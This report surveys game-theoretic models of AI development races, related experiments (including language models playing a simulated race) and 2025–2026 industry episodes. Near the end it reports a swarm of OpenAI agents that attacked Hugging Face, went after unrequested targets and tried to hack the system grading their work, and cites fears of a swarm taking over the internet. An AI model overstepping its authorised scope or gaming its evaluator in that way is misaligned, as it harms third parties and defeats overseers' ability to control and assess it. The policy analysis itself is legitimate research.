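In this model, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. For two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is zero if they know nothing, 33 per cent if each knows its own capability and 42 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities. Teams that know nothing choose a level of safety to suit their average prospects, which here means full precautions. Once they know their own capabilities, weak teams skimp on safety, but strong teams cannot add to the full precautions they were already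 taking. Once they also know each other's, even two very capable teams will skimp if their capabilities are close. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case in which true information does harm.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so that a team with a lower score can still win. In this version, a race between two states is usually safer when information about their capabilities is public rather than private, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. Public information makes the race more dangerous only when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

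Today's frontier looks most like the bottom row of the table, since benchmarks publicise how capable each developer's released models are and the leaders are close together. This weakens the case that more developers would make the race safer, because the reversal occurs only when developers know their own capabilities but not their rivals'.

Armstrong and colleagues' main advice on the number of teams is to encourage mergers. Splitting teams up would help only in unusual cases, and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other. They also recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. In the no-information case with µ = 1 and e = 1, merging five teams into two cuts the risk from 80 to 50 per cent, while halving enmity instead cuts it to 60 per cent. To influence µ, they suggest steering research towards approaches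 where taking risks gives little advantage.

### A fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) suggests a different reason to favor mergers. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. The industry's total resources are fixed, so when there are more firms, each has less. In the model, having more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

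A simplified example shows how adding firms can have this effect. Suppose an industry has 60,000 chips, split equally among its firms, and each firm divides its chips between speed and safety. A firm's chance of building AGI first is its share of all the chips working on speed, and the probability that its AGI is safe is the share of its own chips working on safety. Each firm cares only about winning with a safe AGI. Two firms will each put a third of their chips into speed, and three firms will each put in two-fifths. Going from two firms to three therefore raises the number of chips working on speed from 20,000 to 24,000. The chance of catastrophe rises from 33 to 40 per cent, and with five firms it is 44 per cent.

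A firm's chance of winning depends on its share of the industry's speed chips, and when it adds chips it also raises the industry's total. If one of two equal firms increases its speed chips by 1 per cent, its chance of winning therefore rises by only about half a per cent. The rise would be two-thirds of a per cent for one of three equal firms and four-fifths for one of five. Giving up 1 per cent of its safety reduces a firm's expected prize by the same proportion however many rivals it has, so firms with more rivals choose more speed.

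Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from the arrival of AGI. In larger markets, firms still race even though they expect to lose from it.

For example, suppose that a safe AGI is worth 200 to the winner, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent. With two equal firms, each expects ½ × 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = 60 − 40 = 20. With three firms this falls to zero, and with four it is 30 − 40 = −10. All four would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that quits while the others continue gives up its chance of the prize and still faces the catastrophe, so it expects −40, which is worse than the −10 it expects if it stays in. The example understates the harm of adding firms, because it keeps the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent when that chance would rise as firms entered.

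Dziuda describes the same logic in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. The economists think this logic helps explain why some AI leaders warn publicly about catastrophe while spending billions on the technology. It could also explain why a firm might want regulation for selfish reasons, since rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

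The critical size matters for policies that limit computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a small market it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety, but in a crowded market it makes AGI more dangerous. This is probably because the race ends sooner when firms have more resources. Firms that expect to gain from the end of the race then have less need to rush, while firms that expect to lose, most likely because a rival wins, have more reason to try to win immediately. A cap on chips could therefore reduce the risk when there are ten developers but increase it when there are two.

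For this reason Dziuda favours combining a limit on the number of firms with support for those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. But consolidation would also leave deployers with fewer frontier developers to turn to when one failed, a drawback the model does not include.

A firm can also make the race safer by credibly committing to go slowly. In the model, rivals respond by slowing down too, and they can all end up better off. Such a commitment is hard to make believable, because a firm that broke it would gain an advantage.

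The paper supports cautious public entry, even though a government project that put safety before speed would add another developer to the race. Such a project could still reduce the risk by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to be more careful. A new developer's intentions may therefore matter more than the increase in the number of developers.

### When two rivals are the worst number

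Polborn, one of the three economists behind that model, had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion about the effect of having more developers. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology, which for AI could mean deciding how much a system may do independently. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that hits everyone. The probability of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

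In this model, the developer with the loosest restrictions determines the risk for everyone, so a stricter developer falls behind without being any safer. The others therefore loosen their restrictions to match, and all end up at the level set by the developer that most wants to win. If nine developers are careful and one is reckless, all ten will behave recklessly.

In the contest for the prize, a number, α, measures how much a technological advantage counts. If N players are equally strong and one becomes 1 per cent stronger, its chance of winning rises by about α × (N − 1)/N² percentage points. The fraction is a player's chance of winning, 1/N, multiplied by its chance of losing, (N − 1)/N. This product falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.22 with three and 0.19 with four, because a small improvement is less likely to beat a larger field.

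A player in a crowded race gains less by taking risks but has almost as much to lose from a catastrophe. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". The loss is slightly smaller because a catastrophe also destroys the player's chance of the prize, and that chance is lower when there are more rivals.

Polborn gives an example in which the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. The table below shows the probability of catastrophe for this example at two values of α, and adds a case in which the prize is worth three times that loss.

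| Value of prize (catastrophe costs 1) | α | Two players | Three players | Four players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 6.7% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 42% | 39% | 35% |
| 3 | 3 | 47% | 50% | 49% |

Raising α, which makes an advantage count for more, affects the risk far more than adding players does. If an advantage counts for enough, every player abandons all restraint, even when the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe. Adding a third or fourth player reduces the risk only modestly, though a single developer with nobody to beat would choose the safest level.

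Polborn proves that a race is most dangerous with two players, as long as each would gain no more from the prize than it would lose in a catastrophe. If the gain and loss were equal, a player would be indifferent between the status quo and a coin toss between the prize and a catastrophe. Polborn reasonably thinks that almost everyone would refuse that bet if the catastrophe were the end of the world. But the paper also applies the model to lesser catastrophes, such as AI rapidly replacing most jobs. A developer might fare quite well in that case, so it could gain more from the prize than it would lose in the catastrophe. A third player can then make the race more dangerous, as the bottom row shows.

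Even when the prize is small, the comparison makes larger fields look safer than they are, because the percentages describe only the safest equilibrium. Polborn argues that players would naturally coordinate on this one. But there is always another equilibrium in which every player abandons all restraint, since no player can reduce the risk alone.

The comparison also assumes that a new player is no keener to win than the existing ones. When three players value the prize at 0.1 and α is 3, the risk is 6.1 per cent. Adding a fourth player who also values it at 0.1 lowers the risk to 5.2 per cent, but adding one who values it at 0.2 raises the risk to 9.7 per cent. Each new entrant increases the chance that at least one player is unusually reckless, which may well outweigh the small benefit of having more players.

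### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who can cause the disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, and in the example with 60,000 chips, only the winner can cause it, so the more likely a developer is to lose, the less weight it gives to the danger of its own shortcuts.

The contest in the chip example has the same form as Polborn's with α set to 1. In both models, as the number of firms rises from two to three to four, the effect of extra speed on a firm's chance of winning falls from 0.25 to 0.22 to 0.19. But in the chip example, a firm suffers from its own lack of safety only if it wins, and its chance of winning falls faster, from 0.50 to 0.33 to 0.25. Dividing the effect of speed by this chance gives 0.50, 0.67 and 0.75, so risk-taking becomes more worthwhile as firms enter. In Polborn's model, a lower chance of winning doesn't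 reduce the risk in this way, because the loosest player can cause a catastrophe without winning.

The leading developers all have models on sale at the same time, and any of those models could do serious harm, so Polborn's assumption seems more realistic in this respect than a race with a single winner. But Polborn also assumes that the danger lies in the technology itself and begins at the same unknown point for every developer. Under that assumption, if one developer's restrictions are tight enough, equally tight restrictions are enough for all.

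Other disasters arise from a single developer, such as the theft of its model or a mistake in training. If each developer has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4 per cent with two developers and nearly 10 per cent with five. Extra developers would have to make everyone much more careful to offset that increase, and they did not in the cases Gan (2026) calculated in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

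Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. They attribute this to a public-good effect, in which one side's safety work protects both, so each is tempted to leave some of it to the other. In Polborn's model, players cannot rely on one another in this way, because one player's caution is useless if another has looser restrictions. Whether extra developers reduce risk depends partly on whether danger comes from the least careful developer or from all of them together.

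The models also differ in how bad losing is compared with a disaster. Enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model can be converted into the size of the prize in Polborn's. If enmity is e, a player gains e by winning instead of losing, and a disaster leaves a loser worse off by 1 − e, so the prize relative to the disaster is e/(1 − e). An enmity of 0.5 corresponds to a prize of 1, the limit of Polborn's proof. An enmity of 1 means that losing is as bad as a disaster, and it corresponds to an infinite prize. At that extreme, the risk in Polborn's model rises with every extra player, so the two models agree.

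Developers would have less to fear from losing the race if the prize were shared more evenly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts Armstrong and colleagues' model to one such policy, in which firms promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Easy switching between vendors might have a similar effect. If customers can still switch to a better AI model released six months later, its developer loses less by being late. But if customers move at once to whichever model is newest, easy switching makes each small lead more valuable and raises α.

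Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are so confident about fragmentation because they assume that resources are fixed. That is plausible over a few months, because chip production cannot expand quickly and a new developer has to outbid others for supplies. It is not plausible over several years, because spending on cloud computing is growing fast and new developers attract money that existing ones might never have received. A developer that keeps its chips when a rival enters can also keep the safety work those chips support, but it still faces more competition, so the pressure towards speed would not disappear.

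Developers in the three models cannot learn from their rivals' mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also make firms wait to deploy AI, because a firm that lets its rivals go first can learn from their experiments at no cost to itself. Such learning requires that someone survive the mistake, so the finding fits faulty products better than an irreversible catastrophe. Even with products, firms may rush when being first brings an advantage, and Choi and colleagues find this more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

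Experiments have not yet settled whether more developers make a race more dangerous. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play companies in races with up to five players. Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily as the number of players grew, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so their choices are poor evidence of how companies would behave.

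Real developers can also watch one another for years and change course, whereas a one-shot model gives them a single decision. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that decide when to stop developing. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops and knows that the other is rational, they push the technology only up to a limit, though a disaster can still happen before they reach it.

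## What makes rival developers race or hold back?

A developer that postpones its next model gives safety research more time, but also postpones its income and may lose its lead. Gan calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it. That amount depends heavily on whether the developer decides alone or under a rule that delays its rivals too.

### The price of a month

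Gan's model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer gives a fixed 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between research on stronger models and serving customers. The more it gives to research on stronger models, the sooner the period ends. The danger of a catastrophe, which would destroy every developer's business, grows with the power of the models and shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates. In the baseline, a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later stage.

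Moving slowly has its own danger, because developers spend more months running models that are already risky. Gan subtracts this added risk from the benefit of the extra safety knowledge and calls the result the value of a month. It is measured in cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate summed over the whole period, so a value of 1 per cent means that one more month's delay lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01.

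Suppose three equal developers each produce a third of the danger. If one waits a month while its rivals carry on, it removes only a third of the danger that a month's delay by all three would remove. Waiting lowers its expected value by 0.25 per cent because its income arrives later, and by another 2.5 per cent because it becomes less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership. It will therefore wait only if its own delay is worth at least 2.75 per cent, which means a delay by all three must be worth at least 8.25 per cent.

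For N developers, the threshold is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. With that κ, a developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of the prize instead of 33 per cent. For three developers, the threshold has these parts:

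- **Discounting**, r, adds 0.25 per cent, because money that comes later is worth less.
- **Uncounted harm to rivals**, (N − 1)r, adds 0.50 per cent. A developer that speeds up endangers three businesses but considers only the loss of its own.
- **The contest for the prize**, κ(N − 1)π, adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent.

Gan rounds the total to 8.3 per cent. Under a common rule, the threshold is only 0.25 per cent, because everyone is delayed together, so nobody falls behind, and the threshold reflects the danger to all three businesses. Developers can therefore each refuse a long delay when they decide separately, even if they would jointly gain from it.

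The table gives Gan's results for the baseline, in which three racing developers have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Case | Computing power for research on stronger models | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three developers, no contest (κ = 0) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers, κ halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
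| Two developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The threshold rises from 5.0 per cent with two developers to 8.3 per cent with three and 10.6 per cent with four. The fourth developer adds little to the risk because all four have no more computing power left to move into research. The common rule amounts to almost a halt. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent.

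These comparisons assume that adding developers raises the total danger only if they also speed up. Gan tries another version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of danger. The formula then gives thresholds of 7.5 per cent for two developers, 8.25 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three, each developer is a little more willing to wait, but the total risk still rises because there are more of them.

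### What the numbers assume

Gan's inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into research on stronger models, and chooses the κ that makes this an equilibrium. With these inputs fixed, only the contest can make speed valuable enough for developers in the model to refuse a month's delay that would remove so much danger. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce that behaviour, but it is not evidence that the real contest is that strong.

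Gan repeats the exercise assuming a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe if developers race. A common rule lowers that chance to 3.8 per cent, a difference of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the earlier exercise. Racing developers accept a month's delay if it is worth at least 1.7 per cent. That threshold is about seven times the one under a common rule, down from 33 times.

Removing the contest alone also closes less of the gap at this lower level of danger, 69 per cent compared with 91 per cent in the baseline. Removing it after developers already count the harm to their rivals closes only another 20 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in the baseline. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted harm multiply each other's effects. A developer that counts only a third of the harm it causes gives three times as much relative weight to every benefit of speed, including the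 prize.

If the risk of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, the model predicts fast development even without competition. At 10 per cent, for example, a month's delay at the assumed pace is worth 0.63 per cent, less than the 0.75 per cent needed to justify waiting, given discounting and uncounted harm. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys did not ask about a race at full speed, so the right figure for the model is probably higher. Still, someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely has less reason to blame competition for the speed of AI development.

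### Restraint by one developer or by all

A developer that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. In Gan's model of three developers, if one slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction a common rule would bring.

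Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whose model the previous section described, are more hopeful that a credible promise to go slowly will make rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. In the baseline, a small slowdown by one developer has no effect on the others, but with a smaller prize, they would respond by speeding up.

More safety work also reduces risk less than it appears to. If every developer raises its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, racing developers respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, at the expense of customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also controlled the pace. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House that covers safety controls but not speed, so Gan expects it to leave the incentive to race unchanged.

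Open research would slow the race as much as a common rule would, at least in the ideal case where every developer publishes its findings at once. No developer could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each developer's research would also move the whole industry forward, so its effect on the danger everyone faces would stay in proportion to its effect on how soon everyone reaches the goal. A developer choosing for itself would therefore make the same trade-off between danger and speed that a common rule would set.

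In practice, developers publish late and keep some research secret, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish. Open-weight developers usually release a finished model rather than sharing each discovery as they make it. Gan's result is therefore not evidence that open-weight models slow the race. Gan's model also leaves out the harm that outsiders could do with published research.

### When waiting pays both firms

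Developers in Gan's model choose one speed and keep to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Their safety threshold is the level of capability that is safe given the current state of safety research. It rises at a constant speed, g, slower than the firms' full speed. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, a disaster can end both firms' profits.

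This model has no finish line. A firm moving at full speed raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate, β. If both race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both keep to the safety threshold, profits grow only at g(α − β), but there is no danger.

Suppose two firms are tied at the threshold, and that the hazard rate above it is a constant, λ. If r is now the discount rate in this model, a firm with a current profit of 1 a year has a value of

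1/(r + λ − (α − β)) if both race, and 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the hazard λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The right-hand side is the extra growth firms give up by pacing. If the hazard rises as firms move further above the threshold, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

For example, let α be 40 per cent a year, β 30 per cent, the discount rate 20 per cent and g one half. Racing adds half of 10 per cent, or 5 per cent a year, to growth. If the hazard is 10 per cent a year, racing is worth 5 years of current profit and pacing is worth 6.7. If the hazard is 3 per cent, racing is worth 7.7 years, so both firms prefer to race.

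That both firms prefer pacing does not guarantee that they will pace. Fudenberg and Koh first look for equilibria in which firms respond only to the current positions of the two firms and the threshold. They find three regions:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | below 5% a year | Racing is an equilibrium, and tied firms cannot sustain permanent pacing |
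| Between that and (1 − g)α | 5% to 20% | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | above 20% | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing at all times is not |

The upper limit is higher because it applies when the rival will race whatever happens. A leader that slows down then loses its own growth, at a rate of up to α, and the rival's progress still hurts it. The leader slows down only if the hazard is high enough to make even a brief period of safety worth the lost growth.

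In the middle region, each firm races if it expects the other to race, although both would earn more by pacing. A believable assurance could move them from the racing equilibrium to the pacing one. Below the lower limit, assurances are useless because the firms earn more by racing, even after allowing for the disaster. Racing might still be bad for society, since the model counts only the firms' own losses.

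In this model, fiercer rivalry can make pacing possible at lower levels of danger. If β rises while α stays the same and the hazard is constant, each firm takes more of its profit from the other, so both gain less from racing together. This reduces the lower limit but leaves the upper one unchanged. But racing also remains an equilibrium as long as the hazard is below the upper limit.

Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms sacrifice less growth by keeping to the threshold. Making disasters less likely above the threshold makes pacing harder to sustain, because racing becomes more attractive. Some kinds of safety work therefore encourage speed, as in Gan's model. Pacing is also easier to sustain when firms are patient, because they give more weight to the greater dangers that come later in a race.

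Restraint also has to start early enough. If the leader is only a little above the threshold, it may pause until safety research and its rival catch up. If it is far above, it keeps racing, because a pause would mean a long period of lost growth while its existing systems remained dangerous. An agreement to keep pace with safety research may therefore fail once capability has moved too far ahead.

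### What rivals can see

A firm that holds back needs to know whether its rival is doing the same. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a delay between building a system and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm can then pretend to hold back while racing in private. By the time the rival notices and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead that it will keep.

In the earlier example, if the hazard is 6 per cent a year, firms can sustain pacing only when the delay is shorter than about five months. At 10 per cent, they can sustain it with a delay of up to 2.4 years. At 20 per cent or more, they can sustain it whatever the delay, because each would hold back even without the threat of retaliation. The calculation assumes that unreleased systems are harmless, which may not be true of real ones.

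Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal progress. Even a selfish firm might welcome this, because its rival would have less reason to fear a hidden lead, and both could then keep to the slower pace and earn more.

Armstrong and colleagues' model gave a reason to keep capabilities secret, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities adds danger only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of two states, a state's odds of winning are e^(m × its lead in performance), where m measures how decisive a lead is.

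A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, and a 99 per cent chance if m is 50. Two states that discover they are close have much more reason to cut precautions when m is 50 than when it is 1.

Developers can rush needlessly when they don't know how far along a rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute part of the American haste to build the first nuclear bomb to uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb, later said he would have done nothing for the American one had he known that Germany would fail.

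Emery-Xu and colleagues ask what happens when rivals learn how capable each already is, while Fudenberg and Koh ask whether a firm can see that its rival has sped up. Today's benchmarks mostly provide information about current capability. They show that the leading released models are close, which could intensify a decisive race, but they reveal little about the unreleased models that could undermine an agreement to slow down.

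### Falling behind in the laboratory

Theoretical models differ on how a developer will behave once it falls behind. Weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take more risks because they have little to lose. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rivalry between states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

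Domingos and Han tested this with people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

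Each player earned 1 unit in a round if both chose safe development and 2 if both chose unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent if they had done so in every round.

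From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The data did not support Domingos and Han's prediction that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, or their prediction that choices in a separate gambling task would help to predict choices in the race.

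The payoffs may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe development each earn 9 units plus half the prize, a total of 59. If one of them takes a single shortcut, that player stands to earn 110.4 units, including the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, one unsafe round in nine brings only a 10 per cent chance of losing it all, so the shortcut is worth about 99 units on average. Taking the shortcut in every round would be worth only 12. Because a small lead wins the whole prize, a single shortcut is very tempting even when taking one every round would be foolish.

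A player's choice depended most clearly on what the rival had just done. The odds of choosing unsafe development more than doubled after the rival had chosen it, in a model that controlled for the player's own last choice and position in the race. The link between falling behind and unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when Domingos and Han excluded first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

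Domingos and Han describe these findings as exploratory, because they looked for them after the planned tests had failed. The tendency to copy a rival is better supported than the effect of falling behind. It also fits the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Players can therefore end up racing recklessly even if most of them would be careful against a careful rival.

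Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 per cent of the time. Three Google Gemini models chose it between 73 and 83 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human average of 56 per cent. But individual people varied across almost the whole range, while most of the models kept to a narrow set of patterns.

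The models also responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. When Pham and colleagues told it to play an executive who liked risk, the pattern reversed, with 63 per cent unsafe choices when it was leading and 50 per cent when it was last. They suspect this was because unsafe choices had put the riskiest players in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development about 85 per cent of the time, whatever its position.

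Instructions about personality had much larger effects than position. Among the models that played with a full range of personalities, changing the executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A separate check of a small Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B, revealed the poor tracking of the race mentioned in the previous section. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 per cent of the time.

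### Ordinary failures and late arrivals

Unlike the catastrophes in these models, a faulty diagnostic assistant does not ruin the vendor's rivals, and may even send them customers. If each vendor's failures destroy only its own business, the vendor takes the whole loss into account, and with three vendors Gan's formula gives a threshold of 2.75 per cent a month instead of 8.25. The number of vendors hardly matters in this case, though it matters a great deal when they share a catastrophe. If the prize stays the same size, the threshold is 2.5 per cent with two vendors, 2.7 with four and 2.5 with five.

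But most product failures do not destroy the vendor. If a failure would cost the vendor only a tenth of its value, it gains only a tenth as much from avoiding one, so the threshold rises tenfold, to 27.5 per cent. A vendor that expects to survive its mistakes therefore has more reason to hurry. Neither figure includes the harm to patients, which the vendor counts only if customers or courts force it to.

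The laboratory race is closer to this situation than the formal models are, because only the player who took shortcuts could suffer the setback. Players still chose unsafe development more than half the time. Some product failures, however, hurt a whole industry. For example, a scandal over one assistant can make hospitals distrust all of them. Vendors would then share a reason for restraint, though a much weaker one than fear of a catastrophe.

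The models' results also depend on κ, which represents how much a developer loses by arriving late. Gan interprets a moderate κ as a market where being first helps but customers can still switch to a later model. Halving κ while keeping three developers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent, a slightly larger reduction than removing one developer achieves. In that scenario, making it easier for latecomers to sell would reduce the risk about as much as a merger, while leaving deployers with all three suppliers.

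However, late sales would not end the pressure to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms sell their products throughout and there is no final prize, but they still race when the hazard is low because a more capable firm earns more while its lead lasts. The leading models of late 2026 are less than two months apart by Epoch AI's measure. With Gan's κ, a two-month lead over two level rivals would raise a developer's chance of winning the prize only from 33 to 37 per cent. Even that small advantage can make waiting unprofitable when a month's delay removes little danger.

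Customers have no way to punish an unsafe product in either model. Gan's developers earn nothing from serving customers during the race, and profits in Fudenberg and Koh's model depend on capability, not safety. If a bank refuses to buy an assistant until the vendor has tested it, the vendor has a reason to wait, and neither model includes that reason.

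## What have AI vendors done under competitive pressure?

Executives often mention rivals, including in memos, so it is fairly easy to find cases where competition changed what an AI vendor did. It is much harder to tell whether safety suffered or improved as a result, because vendors seldom publish what they would have tested with more time. The strength of the evidence on each question varies a great deal across the episodes of 2025 and 2026.

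### OpenAI's code red

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and on December 1 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red". According to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, Altman told employees to delay plans for ads in ChatGPT and work on improving the models. The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT 52 after code red push* adds that OpenAI reportedly paused projects outside its core business and reassigned teams to speed up development.

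OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was due in late December. Newswav's *OpenAI rushes out new AI model after ‘code red’ declared* reported that the release had been moved up to December 9 at the earliest. OpenAI released the model on December 11, apparently ten to twenty days ahead of the original schedule and less than a month after GPT-5.1.

OpenAI denied that it had timed the release in response to Google. In Kahn (2025), *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications business, said the code red helped with the release but did not determine its timing. Other executives said outside customers, including Shopify and the legal start-up Harvey, had been trying the model for several weeks. If so, OpenAI had a working version before the code red.

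Both accounts can be true. OpenAI could not have built a new model in the ten days after a rival surprised it, but it could have released a nearly finished one sooner. According to a report carried by techyes, the earlier date was due to pressure from competitors, but OpenAI's release dates also often move because of development problems or a shortage of servers.

The episode is good evidence that competition affects release dates, but it provides little evidence about safety. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* reports that some employees apparently wanted to postpone the release to develop the model further, which need not mean safety testing. Simo said that GPT-5.2 was better on almost every dimension of safety and that OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. Simo had a strong reason to say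 so, since a new lawsuit that day alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to a murder-suicide.

The earlier release cut up to twenty days of safety tests if OpenAI had set aside late December for them. If the tests were already over, it only got the model to customers sooner. We can't tell which happened without the test schedule.

Altman later told CNBC that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared. OpenAI had apparently reacted to an expected loss that mostly did not happen.

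### A proposal to slow down together

Many people who build frontier models think competition stops their employers from slowing down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

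The people who signed the statement see their companies' decisions from the inside, so their view deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But the statement describes a general pressure without identifying a safeguard that any company dropped because of it, and people who blame competition were more likely to sign.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more detailed proposal on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months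 an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

Amodei defines pacing as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. This does not mean halting research. He thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about how dangerous ones would behave. He thinks current models can reveal a lot, so an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

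Under the plan, each frontier developer first gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has. Developers in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Their governments help, because some of this coordination would be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

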